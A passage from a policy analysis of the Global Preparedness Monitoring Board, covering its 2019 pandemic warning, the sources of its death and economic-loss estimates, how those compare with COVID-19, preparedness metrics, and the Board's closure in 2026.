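| Supervolcanoes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Natural pandemics | Only once an outbreak begins | No | Partly | Yes, but governments may hide outbreaks |
| Chemical weapons | Partly, through inspections | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear war | No | Yes, nine governments | No | No |

Supervolcanoes are the hazard most like asteroids. Instruments can detect volcanic unrest, and a volcano cannot evade them. But the signs are harder to interpret than an orbit, and many governments would have to prepare food supplies, whereas an asteroid mission requires only a few space agencies. Nuclear war is almost the opposite case. Only nine governments have the weapons, but each could see a fixed rule about when to disarm or stand down as an advantage for its rivals.

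Timing probably mattered too, because SMPAG agreed its thresholds in 2017, before anyone knew which countries the next dangerous asteroid would threaten. Negotiations would be much harder once those countries were known. A deflection that fell short could move the impact from one country to another, so governments along the asteroid's possible path might disagree about whether to try it. The thresholds set when the agencies start planning, but not who would decide whether to launch.

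## The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's 2019 warning

Unlike the ozone panels and the asteroid bodies, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board had no advance agreement on how anyone would respond to its findings. In September 2019 it warned that a fast-spreading respiratory disease could kill tens of millions of people and that the world was not prepared. The WHO declared the outbreak of a new coronavirus a global emergency 134 days later, on 30 January 2020.

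Almost nobody could have carried out the Board's main recommendations in 134 days, so its warning is a weaker example of neglect than it appears. The better evidence is that other experts had been giving similar warnings for more than a decade.

### Why the WHO and the World Bank created the Board

The Board was a response to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa from 2014 to 2016. More than 30,000 people fell ill, and the three worst-hit countries lost about $2.8 billion in output, according to a background paper on respiratory pandemics that Nuzzo, Mullen and colleagues (2019) of Johns Hopkins University wrote for the Board. The UN was late to decide who should lead its response. Later reviews found systematic failures in how international organizations had handled the epidemic.

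The WHO and the World Bank convened the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in May 2018 to build on the work of the UN Secretary-General's panel and subsequent task force on health crises. According to the Board's *A World at Risk* (2019), most earlier commissions had a time limit and often looked at a single agency or sector. Once they disbanded, they could not check whether anyone had followed their advice. The Board had an initial term of five years and a permanent staff, and it could examine governments, UN agencies and donors.

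The board's 15 members served as individuals, but many held senior posts. The co-chairs were Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway and former head of the WHO, and Elhadj As Sy, who ran the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies. The health ministers of Russia and Rwanda were members. Anthony Fauci, who directed the US institute for infectious diseases, and George Gao, who directed China's centre for disease control, were also members and would soon have prominent roles in their countries' responses to COVID-19.

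The Board described itself as independent of its two conveners, although the WHO housed its staff. The German government, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the health organization Resolve to Save Lives funded it. The Board's members included Wellcome's director and a senior Gates Foundation executive. Both foundations had helped to start the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, so these members had some interest in the Board calling for more spending on such research. But the Board also criticized its conveners, writing that the World Bank's emergency fund for pandemics was not working and that the WHO's system for coordinating countries was overstretched.

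The Board could assess preparedness, identify gaps and urge leaders to fill them. It could not inspect countries or require them to respond, because two international organizations had convened it as an advocate and no treaty gave it those powers.

A legal duty might not have helped much. The International Health Regulations already oblige governments to maintain the ability to detect, report and respond to outbreaks, but in 2018 only about a third of countries had the required capacities.

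### Where the death toll came from

The Board published its report on 18 September 2019. It had commissioned seven background papers, on governance, countries' capacities, research, finance, community trust, respiratory pandemics and recent Ebola outbreaks. The Board's conveners supplied some of the evidence about their own fields, with the WHO writing the paper on countries' capacities and the World Bank the one on finance.

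The main scenario was a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic, which the Board said had killed as many as 50 million people, or 2.8 per cent of the world's population. It estimated that a similar disease today could kill 50 to 80 million. However, 2.8 per cent of the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion is over 200 million, and the Board did not explain the difference.

The explanation is almost certainly in one of the two sources it cited, *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (2006). Murray, Lopez and colleagues used death registers from 1918 to 1920 to calculate how many more people died than usual, then estimated how this excess depended on income per person. Death rates varied more than thirtyfold among the 27 countries studied and were highest in the poorer ones. Because most countries have since become richer, the method predicts a lower death rate today. HealthDay's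 *New flu pandemic could kill 62 million people* reports an estimate of 62 million deaths for a pandemic in 2004, with a range of 51 to 81 million. About 96 per cent would be in developing countries.

This assumes that income protects people from a new virus about as well now as it did a century ago. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson thought the study might be too optimistic about rich countries, where it implied a death rate only a third as high as in 1918 (CIDRAP's *Study*).

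The Board's other source for the figure was the paper by Nuzzo and colleagues, which the Board had commissioned. They gave a much higher estimate of 100 to 400 million deaths. They started from 50 to 100 million deaths in 1918 and pointed out that the world's population had since grown fourfold. Rich countries would benefit from modern medicine, but poor countries with weak health systems might do as badly as before or worse. This method, which they call "simple arithmetic", is much cruder than a statistical model. Still, the Board's report does not mention that one of its two cited sources put the possible toll at up to five times the Board's highest figure.

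The Board's chapter "Preparing for the worst" describes a scenario with 80 million deaths, about 1 per cent of humanity. Even 400 million deaths would be about half the 10 per cent threshold for a global catastrophe.

Nuzzo and colleagues considered a worse scenario, a disease as contagious as measles and as deadly as SARS or Ebola, with no vaccine and no existing immunity. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 for Ebola in 2014. They also discussed an attacker who engineered a pathogen and released it several times, but they did not estimate deaths for either case. The Board warned of engineered pathogens but did not include them in its figures. An assessment body concerned with extreme outcomes would have needed to estimate the deaths such cases could cause.

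### Where the economic loss came from

The Board attributed its figure of nearly 5 per cent of the world economy to the World Bank, one of its conveners, but cited a 2014 article from the broadcaster CNBC.

The number goes back at least to *Evaluating the Economic Consequences of Avian Influenza* (2006), in which the World Bank economists Burns, van der Mensbrugghe and Timmer reported simulations of a mild, a moderate and a severe flu pandemic. In the severe one, based on the 1918 pandemic, 71 million people died and world output fell by 4.8 per cent in the first year. They left out their source study's fourth and deadlier "ultra" scenario, which was not based on any known pandemic.

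They also modelled a pandemic like that of 1918 in a different way, to see what caused the losses:

| Cause | Loss of world output |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.4 per cent |
| Illness and absence from work | 0.9 per cent |
| Efforts to avoid infection | 1.9 per cent |
| Total, after rounding | 3.1 per cent |

About 60 per cent of the simulated damage came from people avoiding planes, hotels, shops and restaurants. That result depends on the assumption that spending on air travel, tourism, restaurant meals and public transport would fall by 20 per cent over the year. Burns and colleagues called their simulations "purely illustrative" and expected the real costs to be very different.

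The caveat was later dropped. The Bank's 4.8 per cent figure reappeared in an internal report two years later, and CIDRAP's *World Bank says flu pandemic could cost $3 trillion* (2008) described it as an increase on the earlier 3.1 per cent without explaining the change. The two figures probably come from different models. In 2019 the Board still used $3 trillion, although 4.8 per cent of that year's much larger economy would have been over $4 trillion.

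### Nobody predicted 80 million deaths in 36 hours

Some news reports claimed that the pandemic would kill 80 million people within 36 hours. The headline on Medical Xpress' *World unprepared for global pandemic that could wipe out 80 million people* (2019) gave the time as "less than 36 hours", and The Swaddle's *Flu‑Like Viral Pandemic Will Soon Kill 80 Million* also gave 36 hours.

The Board wrote that people can travel anywhere in the world in less than 36 hours. It took this claim from Nuzzo and colleagues, who used it to explain why a disease would spread faster now than in the age of steamships. Africa Check's *Yes, WHO report warns global flu outbreak could circle world* quotes the Board's original sentence.

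PreventionWeb's *World at risk of pandemics that could kill millions, panel warns* presented the 36-hour travel time as the time the disease would take to spread around the world. Other outlets then reported it as the time in which the deaths would occur. Both versions are wrong. One infected passenger could carry a virus to another continent in 36 hours, but an epidemic there would take weeks or months to grow. The 1918 pandemic lasted about two years, and Burns and colleagues cite an estimate that a new flu would take at least 180 days to spread worldwide.

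The error made the warning sound absurd and hid its most useful part. Governments could do almost nothing if 80 million people died in 36 hours, but a pandemic that takes months gives them time to isolate patients, close schools and develop a vaccine.

### The seven actions

The Board asked for seven actions and wanted leaders to meet 15 progress indicators by September 2020. The table gives one indicator for each action.

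| Who should act | What the Board wanted | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of government | Meet their duties under the health regulations and pay for preparedness | Countries that have assessed their capacities have a costed plan and have started on it |
| The G7, G20, G77 and regional organizations | Keep their promises on preparedness | They monitor their own commitments |
| All countries | Build strong systems under a senior coordinator | The 59 countries with national plans name a coordinator |
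| Countries, donors and international organizations | Prepare for a lethal respiratory pandemic | Donors set timelines for a universal flu vaccine |
| The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank | Treat poor preparedness as an economic risk | They include it in regular reviews of countries |
| Donors | Give more money to the poorest countries and the WHO | The WHO's emergency fund receives $100 million a year |
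| The United Nations | Decide who leads in an emergency | It holds two system-wide exercises, one of them on a deliberate release |

Some of these indicators are easy to check, such as the number of exercises, but others are hard to judge, such as whether "fewer, but better harmonized" organizations coordinate preparedness. Only the indicator for the WHO's fund includes a sum of money. Several measure administrative steps more than readiness, since a country could name a coordinator without having any masks.

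### The scenario compared with COVID-19

COVID-19 was much less deadly than the Board's scenario but at least as expensive. Stauffer and colleagues estimate that it caused 6 to 20 million deaths, well below the scenario's 50 million. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020, when forecasters had expected it to grow by roughly 3 per cent, so the shortfall was around 6 per cent.

| Pandemic | Deaths | Loss of world output in the first year |
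|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, moderate | 14 million | 2 per cent |
| Burns and colleagues, severe | 71 million | 4.8 per cent |
| Global Preparedness Monitoring Board | 50–80 million | Nearly 5 per cent |
| Nuzzo and colleagues | 100–400 million | Not estimated |
| COVID-19 | 6–20 million | About 6 per cent below expectations |

COVID-19's death toll was close to the World Bank's moderate scenario, but its economic cost exceeded that of the severe one. The most likely reason is that the simulations assumed governments would do no more to limit the spread than they had in earlier pandemics. In 2020 many governments closed schools, workplaces and borders. These measures and people's own caution saved lives but greatly reduced output. A deadlier disease could make people even more cautious, so economic losses may not rise in proportion to deaths.

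### Was the warning right?

The Board was right about the kind of disease. Nuzzo and colleagues had listed coronaviruses among the seven virus groups whose features made them most likely to start a pandemic. They noted that earlier reviews had concentrated on influenza and that few, if any, had examined other respiratory diseases of this kind.

They also described many of the problems that COVID-19 later caused. People could spread such a disease before they had symptoms, and health workers would soon have too many contacts to trace. Hospitals could run out of masks and gowns. The public might distrust a vaccine that seemed rushed. The Board added that countries would probably keep scarce medical supplies for themselves. These predictions are better evidence of expertise than the death toll, because they were specific and could have turned out wrong.

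The Board's main warning could hardly have been wrong, because it included no probability or date. The Board called the threat "very real" and said the chance of a pandemic was growing, citing 1,483 epidemic events between 2011 and 2018. That count is weak evidence about rare, severe pandemics, and it partly depends on how well countries detect small outbreaks. If the Board had published the same report in 2009 or 2014, people would have called it alarmist for years. COVID-19 arrived soon after the 2019 report largely by chance, which makes the Board look better at forecasting than it was.

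The Board's job was to monitor preparedness, so the fairest way to judge it is by its claim that the world was not ready, which was clearly correct.

### Was it heard?

News organizations in several countries covered the report, and DW's *World unprepared for pandemic, panel warns* and The Week's *A world at risk* both repeated the comparison with 1918. Public-health specialists already agreed with the message. One month later, on 18 October, the Johns Hopkins centre that had written the background paper ran an exercise in New York with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, simulating a pandemic caused by a fictional new coronavirus (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* and *2019 Annual Report*).

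The exercise shows that experts took this danger seriously, but it is not evidence that governments had responded to the Board. The organizers were already close to the Board's work and must have planned the event well before the report came out.

Several of the Board's members held senior government posts, so at least some officials knew about the warning. It is less clear whether it reached the people who control budgets. Finance ministers had no obligation to read the report, and one who relied on the headlines might reasonably have dismissed it.

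The Board's message was also familiar. *Scientific American* had covered the study by Murray and colleagues under the headline *A Flu Pandemic Today Could Kill As Many As 80 Million People*, 13 years before the Board used the same upper figure. In 2006 Burns and colleagues called a human flu pandemic at some point "virtually inevitable", citing the WHO, and urged governments to prepare plans they could use at short notice. In 2011, after the H1N1 flu pandemic, a WHO review committee concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe one. The US National Academy of Medicine called infectious disease a "neglected dimension of global security" in 2016. In 2017 an international working group on finance criticized the cycle of "panic and neglect", a phrase the Board then borrowed.

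The Board knew that many of these groups' recommendations had not been acted on. It responded mainly by planning to continue monitoring and publish further reports. This was a sensible improvement on disbanding, but it still depended on governments heeding the reports.

### Could anyone have acted in time?

Most of the work the Board asked for takes years. No country could have built a network of laboratories or trained enough nurses between September 2019 and January 2020, and a universal flu vaccine would not have stopped a coronavirus. Other steps had to wait for a scheduled decision. The Board wanted WHO members to agree to higher contributions at their 2020 assembly, and the World Bank expected to have a new design for its pandemic fund in mid-2020. All 15 indicators were due in September 2020, so leaders could have been on schedule without having met any of them when the emergency began.

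Some of the relevant work had started before the report, so it is not evidence that anyone followed the Board's advice. By July 2019, 59 countries had national plans and 51 had calculated their cost. CEPI had raised $750 million for vaccines by June. There is no clear example of a government that changed course in those 134 days because of the report.

Governments could quickly have named someone to lead the response, ordered more protective equipment or rehearsed their plans. Donors could also have refilled the WHO's emergency fund, which held only $8 million in July 2019 after heavy spending on Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A rich government could easily have afforded the $92 million needed to reach the Board's target. But the fund exists to pay for the first day or two of a response, so more money would probably have helped the WHO without changing the course of the pandemic.

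The timing is a much better excuse for what governments failed to do after September 2019 than for what they failed to do before it. They had had 13 years since the World Bank's simulations, and about eight since the WHO committee's report, to stockpile masks, expand laboratories and agree how to share vaccines.

Nuzzo and colleagues described RNA vaccines as highly promising but still without a licensed product. Research on these vaccines allowed regulators to authorize COVID-19 vaccines by the end of 2020. This was far faster than earlier vaccine development, though well short of the Board's long-term goal of having a vaccine ready within weeks.

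### Why governments did so little

One explanation, which is partly true, is that the Board told everyone to act, so no one in particular was responsible. It praised individual countries, including Nigeria for controlling Ebola and South Korea for containing a suspected second outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. But it directed most of its criticism at groups, so no government had to defend its own record. For example, it criticized the G7 because its members had promised four times to help 76 countries but had not monitored whether they did.

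But the Board did address many of its demands to specific recipients, telling the WHO, the World Bank, the IMF and the UN Secretary-General what each should do. The health regulations go further and place a legal duty on each government. Most countries still fell short, so naming who is responsible is not enough.

Lack of money better explains why poor countries were unprepared. The Board reported that, as of 2019, no country had fully financed its national plan for health emergencies. An acceptable level of preparedness would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year, which is a lot for a government that can barely pay for maternity care. The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries had $75 billion, but governments could decide how to use their share, and most spent it on roads or schools instead.

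That can't be the reason in rich countries, where $2 per person is a tiny share of the health budget. Preparedness also looks like an excellent investment. The Board cited an estimate that spending $1.9 to $3.4 billion a year on human and animal health systems would bring benefits of more than $30 billion. The benefit is plausible as a rough average, since a 1% annual chance of losing $3 trillion also comes to $30 billion a year. At those odds, however, voters would see only the cost in the 99 years out of 100 when no such loss was due.

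Weak political reward for preparedness therefore probably matters most in rich countries. A leader who prevents an outbreak has no visible result to point to, and the pandemic may come long after they leave office. Much of the benefit also goes to other countries, which gives each government a reason to let others pay. The mildness of the 2009 pandemic may have added to the problem by making later warnings seem exaggerated.

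This explanation fits the pattern of reform better than the idea that governments never act, because they often act just after a crisis, though mainly on the problem they have just had. The agreement that followed the 2006 dispute over flu samples did not cover coronaviruses. After Ebola, the WHO created a new emergencies programme. South Korea contained its suspected MERS cases in 2018, three years after the disease had spread through its hospitals. But many governments do not act even after a crisis. Only 32 countries wrote or revised a flu plan after the 2009 flu pandemic, and a decade later 99 still had no publicly available plan.

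The lack of a trigger is harder to assess. The WHO could already declare an international emergency, as it did in January 2020, but the Board thought such declarations came too late in an outbreak. Countries also had reason to fear one, because other governments tend to respond with bans on travel and trade. During the West African Ebola epidemic, more than a third of the countries bound by the health regulations imposed travel restrictions beyond what the WHO recommended. The Board therefore asked the WHO to create intermediate alert levels that would mobilize help earlier.

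The World Bank's pandemic fund shows that triggers tied to funding can also fail. The fund had a $425 million insurance scheme that would pay out automatically once an outbreak of a listed disease met certain criteria. The Board found that the Bank had set these criteria too high for the insurance to pay when countries needed it. Lower criteria would have released money sooner, but insurers would have charged more.

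An earlier alarm in January 2020 might have gained the world days or weeks, but it could not have replaced years of preparation, because a pandemic trigger only works once there is an outbreak to detect. Asteroid thresholds are more useful because astronomers may find the object decades before it arrives. For pandemics, governments would also need a rule that makes them prepare in ordinary years, such as a fixed share of the health budget or a regular payment into a common fund. The ozone treaty's fund works roughly this way, since countries refill it whether or not there is bad news about the ozone layer.

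## Measuring preparedness after COVID-19

A rule requiring governments to prepare in ordinary years would need a way to check whether they had. Two sets of scores existed before COVID-19. In a Joint External Evaluation, a government volunteers to have outside experts grade its ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Global Health Security Index ranks 195 countries and makes extensive use of those evaluations, according to the Independent Panel's *The current state of Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness and Response monitoring*, which reports a survey of specialists. Because the index and the evaluations share evidence, a country that does well on one will tend to do well on the other, even if both miss something important.

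### Did high scores mean fewer deaths?

Some of the specialists thought the scores did not predict how countries fared in the pandemic. One wrote that the index and the evaluations give an indication of preparedness but "didn't help with COVID". Another, quoted in the Independent Panel's *Improving Monitoring of Pandemic Risk Prevention Preparedness and Response* (2026), thought such scores leave out how vulnerable different countries and regions are to particular pathogens.

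The economist Joseph Stiglitz and four co-authors make a related argument in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, summarized in Health Policy Watch's *Here is the ‘Final Text’ of UN Political Declaration on Pandemics*. They argue that some of the most "prepared" countries responded worst because planners focused on laboratories, vaccines and emergency teams and overlooked inequality. A worker without sick pay, for instance, may be unable to stay at home when officials ask. Stiglitz and his co-authors wrote for a council on inequality and pandemics, so their focus on inequality is unsurprising, but their explanation is plausible.

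The scores could still be useful even though a few high-scoring countries did badly in the pandemic. Comparing every country would be a better test, but raw death rates are misleading. High-scoring countries tend to be rich and have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people. These countries also tend to record deaths more completely.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a disease kills 5 per cent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else, and that old and young people are equally likely to catch it:

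- **Country A** has a high score, and 20 per cent of its people are over 65. Its preparations limit infections to 30 per cent of the population. It suffers 324 deaths per 100,000 people and records all of them.
- **Country B** has a low score, and 3 per cent of its people are over 65. Half the population catches the disease. It suffers 124 deaths per 100,000 people but records only a third of them, or 41.

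Country A's preparations saved 216 lives per 100,000 people. If half its population had caught the disease, 540 per 100,000 would have died. The official death rates don't measure this benefit, and because Country A's is eight times Country B's, its high score looks useless.

A fair test therefore has to adjust for age and for unrecorded deaths. Researchers can estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the normal number, without relying on diagnoses, but they need good death registers or a statistical model to fill the gaps. Even the world total is uncertain. Friends of the High-Level Meeting, a coalition that lobbied for a strong UN declaration on pandemics, uses an estimate of 22 million excess deaths in *As Ebola Deaths Rise, the UN Pandemic Declaration Must Deliver Measurable Commitments* (2026), which is above the highest figure that Stauffer and colleagues gave. For a single country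 without reliable registers, the error could easily be larger than the effect of its preparations.

Researchers can also adjust too much. If rich countries did better partly because they could afford good laboratories, an analysis that adjusts for income will underestimate the benefit of preparedness.

Scores can be useful even if they predict badly. One respondent valued the evaluations because they highlight gaps and show governments and funders where to focus. If evaluators find that a country can't test for Ebola, that gap is worth fixing whether or not the overall score predicts deaths. But a government may try to improve its ranking by doing whatever is cheapest, such as writing a plan it never rehearses.

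### The Board's 90 indicators

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) spent two years developing its own framework and published it in May 2023. As GPMB's *Global health security hangs in the balance* (2025) explains, the framework has 90 indicators in three groups:

- **Risk** covers what makes health emergencies more likely or more dangerous.
- **Prevention, preparedness and resilience** covers the world's ability to stop an emergency or withstand it.
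- **Impact** covers the harm that emergencies do to health, economies and societies.

The Board was trying to assess the world as a whole, including matters no single government controls, such as how well countries coordinate research. It first used the framework in *A Fragile State of Preparedness* (GPMB, 2023), for which it asked experts to assess 30 of the 90 indicators, chosen as the most relevant to equity, leadership and accountability, and coherence. The Board concluded that capacities were inadequate across the indicators it reviewed, though it saw fragile improvements in areas such as regional laboratories.

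The Pandemic Fund that governments created had far less than the $10 billion a G20 panel had proposed. In its first round of grants, countries requested 23 times as much as the fund allocated. The fund couldn't meet demand, though requests don't measure need exactly, because countries may ask for more than they need or not apply at all.

The Board's assessment of independent monitoring is harder to interpret. It listed monitoring both among the areas with significant weaknesses or declining capacity and among those that had improved after COVID-19. Both can be true if monitoring started from a very low level, but a minister reading the summary would struggle to tell whether it was getting better. The Board also had a stake in this assessment, since independent monitoring was its own job.

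### Measuring how long vaccines take to arrive

The delay before poor countries receive a vaccine is a more promising measure because others can check it. In May 2026 the Board reported that mpox vaccines had taken almost two years to reach affected low-income countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines (GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026)). The Indian newspaper Business Standard, describing the same report, put the mpox delay at 24 to 27 months.

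Even this measure requires several decisions:

1. **When to start counting.** The WHO has declared two mpox emergencies since 2022. Counting from the second would give a much shorter delay than counting from the first.
2. **When to stop.** A first shipment may arrive long before most people can get a dose. In the first year of access to COVID-19 vaccines, coverage in low-income countries reached only 3.6 per cent.
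3. **What the delay includes.** Scientists had to invent the COVID-19 vaccines, which took up about 12 of the 17 months and left about five for delivery. An mpox vaccine already existed, so almost all of that delay came from approving, buying and distributing it.

The third decision makes the mpox result look worse than it does in the headline comparison. It also changes the remedy, because the vaccine already existed and faster research would have done little to speed its delivery. But COVID-19 frightened every government and mpox did not, so comparing the two gives only weak support to the Board's claim that the world is moving backwards on access.

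Measuring lives saved is harder. The Board reported in 2023 that vaccines had averted 66 deaths per 10,000 people in high-income and upper-middle-income countries in the first year, compared with 2.7 in low-income countries. Some of this 24-fold difference would have remained even if every country had received the same supply, because low-income countries have younger populations, so fewer of their people would have died without a vaccine.

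In October 2026, governments endorsed the aim of having vaccines, tests and treatments available within 100 days of a pandemic threat, according to allAfrica's *Now Countries Must Make Good On Their Words*. This gives them a target for comparison. But a vaccine could be ready on day 100 and still take two years to reach a poor country, so someone would have to measure both development and delivery. Nobody is required to release money or doses if the target is missed.

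### The Board's last assessment

The vaccine comparison was part of GPMB's *A World on the Edge* (2026), which reviewed the six international health emergencies that began in the previous decade. The Board's staff used databases, national reports and published research to identify which effects were improving, worsening or unclear. The Board concluded that the world was not safer from pandemics and that outbreaks were becoming more frequent and more damaging.

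Six emergencies are too few to establish much of a trend, especially since COVID-19 did far more damage than all the others. According to Business Standard, the WHO detected nearly twice as many health emergency events in 2024 as in 2015. Some of that increase could come from better detection.

The financial evidence is clearer. Health aid had fallen back to levels last seen in 2009. The Board also estimated that pandemic disruption could reduce economic output by more than $50 trillion between 2020 and 2030, or roughly $5 trillion a year. In 2019, it had quoted a total of $3 trillion for a repeat of the 1918 influenza. The new estimate is only as reliable as its forecast of how the economy would have grown without COVID-19, but it suggests that the earlier simulations left out a lot of lasting damage.

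The 2025 and 2026 reports both focused on impact. This let the Board measure real events but limited what it could learn about extreme outcomes, because no emergency in the past decade was worse than COVID-19. Assessing an engineered pathogen that killed 10 per cent of humanity would require models, exercises or expert judgment. The framework's risk indicators could help with that, and in 2025 the Board called for a system to track threats, vulnerabilities and preparedness in real time.

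### What users of monitoring wanted

In September 2025 the Board, the Independent Panel and two other organizations surveyed people who work on pandemics. They sent the survey to hundreds of contacts and received 107 responses, but many respondents skipped the main questions, and only 35 to 45 gave substantive answers.

Of the 37 who gave a view on creating a body to assess pandemic risk, 22 strongly supported it, 11 supported it with conditions and 4 were sceptical or opposed. They disagreed more about how to organize it:

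| Question | One view | The other view |
|---|---|---|
| Should governments endorse the reports? | 46 per cent: yes, and the reports should not prescribe policy | 54 per cent: no, and scientists should be free to prescribe policy |
| Who should provide the staff? | 42 per cent: an international organization such as the WHO | 58 per cent: a fully independent organization |
| Who should pay? | 33 per cent: only governments and international organizations | 67 per cent: philanthropic and private donors too |

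The split on endorsement was about 17 people to 20, so two people changing their minds would have reversed it. Most respondents were based in Europe and North America, and nearly 30 per cent worked on an existing monitoring scheme. Few complete answers came from governments, regulators or funders, whose decisions a monitor is supposed to influence. The survey is useful as specialist opinion, but it can't show that governments want a new body.

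Respondents agreed more on speed. Of the 35 who answered that question, 80 per cent wanted faster reports even if they were less comprehensive. Faster reports would be hard to combine with the government endorsement that Bressler and Alstott want for their panel.

The sceptics doubted that assessments would influence decisions, a problem that a faster report would not solve. One respondent thought global assessments were unlikely to do so unless tailored to the risks that each country or organization already assesses for itself. Another doubted that a body without influence over policy or budgets would have much effect. An epidemiologist working in insurance thought a risk body could help insurers to price pandemic risk and show governments where insurance would be worth buying, which would require probabilities as well as a list of gaps.

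### The Board closes

The Board, which has operated beyond its initial five-year term, is closing because its mandate ends in 2026. It gave no other reason in its May announcement. It asked political leaders there to conclude the Pandemic Agreement, secure funding for preparedness and the first days of a response, and set up a permanent, independent mechanism to track pandemic risk.

The Board scheduled the launch of its closing report, *Getting Ahead of Pandemic Risk*, for 12 October. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the GPMB Capstone Insights Report*, the report draws on the Board's eight years of work to explain why monitoring matters and how it should change. The Board planned to discuss at the event what future monitors would need to inform policy and hold politicians' attention.

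The General Assembly adopted its political declaration on pandemics in New York on the same day, so the closing report came too late to affect the text. Cullinan's *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (2026) reports a vote of 153 to 3. The United States, Israel and Argentina voted against, and New Zealand and Paraguay abstained. The declaration is not binding. International Health Policies' *Equity with Accountability* (2026) notes that the WHO welcomed it as a commitment to sustained investment and international cooperation.

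Monitoring was one item in the text, and much of the public argument was about others. American delegates objected to references to sexual and reproductive health, the Pandemic Agreement and equity. The science board for biological weapons was likewise part of a text that governments disputed for other reasons.

The Friends of the High-Level Meeting thought the July draft of the declaration was weak on monitoring. The draft recognized that the WHO needed to streamline its monitoring and that science- and evidence-based monitoring should be stronger. But such monitoring need not be independent, because the WHO could do it while answering to the governments it was assessing. The Friends wanted the declaration to acknowledge what current monitoring misses, including who gets vaccines and whether plans work in practice. They also called on governments to decide urgently what would replace the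 Board.

The Friends had asked for a follow-up report within three years, but the July draft scheduled it for 2030–31. The adopted text partly meets their request, as governments will review progress in about two years. But the Friends found few measurable commitments or deadlines in it. Their statement on the adopted text mentions no replacement for the Board, which therefore seems to be closing without a successor.

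The Board also complained that governments made no commitment to independent monitoring in their 2023 declaration on pandemics. One survey respondent said that negotiators had dropped an independent monitoring mechanism from the draft Pandemic Agreement too.

The Agreement could eventually fill some of the gap, because its member countries will hold a regular conference that could oversee monitoring. But countries can't sign it until they settle its unfinished annex. allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus* reports that the talks have stalled and that the WHO's members will return to the annex in May 2027. Even after they settle it, enough countries would have to ratify the Agreement.

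Other monitoring will continue. On the day of the vote, the WHO launched a five-year strategy for detecting new health threats within 24 hours. Faster detection could save time in an outbreak, but it would not show whether hospitals have masks or donors have paid what they promised.

### Temporary monitors and rare disasters

The Board lasted eight years, and the worst pandemic in a century struck in its second year. Most temporary monitors of rare disasters would end before such a disaster occurred. The table shows the chance of at least one disaster during a monitor's existence, assuming a constant annual chance. Seventy years is roughly the age of UNSCEAR.

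| Annual chance of the disaster | Within 8 years | Within 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 15 per cent | 76 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 8 per cent | 51 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 per cent | 7 per cent |

An eight-year monitor has a 92 per cent chance of closing before a one-in-a-hundred-year disaster happens. Its funders might reasonably conclude that it had exaggerated the danger, although eight quiet years are what they should expect. Even seven decades without a one-in-a-thousand-year disaster would reveal little about how likely one is.

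Donors are particularly likely to lose interest between pandemics. Less than six years after COVID-19 emerged, the Independent Panel's *Monitoring Pandemic Readiness* (2025) observed that leaders rarely talked about preparedness any more. A monitor that relies on voluntary funding will probably be weakest after a long quiet period, when stockpiles have expired and experienced staff have retired. It also has a reason to make each report sound more alarming than the last.

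Closing a monitoring body also interrupts its measurements. The Board published its framework five years after its founding and could use it for only about three years. An indicator is much more useful when measured the same way for decades, because it can then show whether a country's stockpile, for example, is growing or shrinking. If a successor starts in 2030 with different indicators, its results will be hard to compare with the Board's.

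A permanent mandate would help but wouldn't guarantee a working body, since UNSCEAR and the OPCW's science board both have one and are still short of money. A monitor for rare disasters would need a permanent mandate and enough guaranteed money to repeat its basic measurements, even in years when nobody wanted to pay for a large report.

Pandemic monitors can learn from smaller emergencies. The Friends calculate that the world has been responding to an international health emergency about 70 per cent of the time since the COVID-19 emergency. In 2026 an Ebola outbreak became the second largest on record, and the Friends criticized how slowly money reached the response. A monitor could measure how long those payments took and compare that with the next outbreak. Supervolcano monitors could learn something from smaller eruptions, but there is no similar series of minor cases for nuclear war.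 Its monitors would have to rely much more on exercises and on checking supplies, such as how many months of food a country could distribute after a failed harvest.

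## When separate bodies have written joint assessments

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board could publish a report once its own members agreed on it. In a federation, its successor would also need agreement from bodies that study other hazards and answer to other governments. Separate bodies have worked together this way several times, producing a technical report on ozone and climate, a marine science group that has lasted for more than 50 years, and a study of the Chernobyl accident whose headline death toll left out most of the people who lived in areas contaminated by fallout.

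### Ozone and climate

By the early 2000s, HFCs, the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs, were relevant to both the ozone treaty and the climate treaty. Neither treaty's advisers could easily cover the whole subject alone, because the IPCC had the climate scientists and the ozone treaty's technology panel had the experts on alternative refrigerants.

In October 2002 the parties to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) invited the IPCC and the technology panel to write a report together. The Protocol's parties did the same in November (IPCC, 2003). According to UNFCCC records, three scientists for the IPCC and three experts from the technology panel coordinated the work, and a steering committee oversaw them. *Safeguarding the Ozone Layer and the Global Climate System* (IPCC, 2005), the finished book, explains the atmospheric science in its opening chapters and covers uses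 such as refrigeration, air conditioning, medical sprays and fire protection in later ones.

Two of the IPCC's working groups accepted the report without approving it in detail, according to a library record of the IPCC volume, so no one had to negotiate over its 478 pages. IIR's *IPCC/TEAP Special Report* (2005), a notice from the International Institute of Refrigeration, dates the release of the summary for policymakers to 11 April 2005. The work therefore took about 29 months from the second invitation, roughly half the length of the shortest IPCC cycle.

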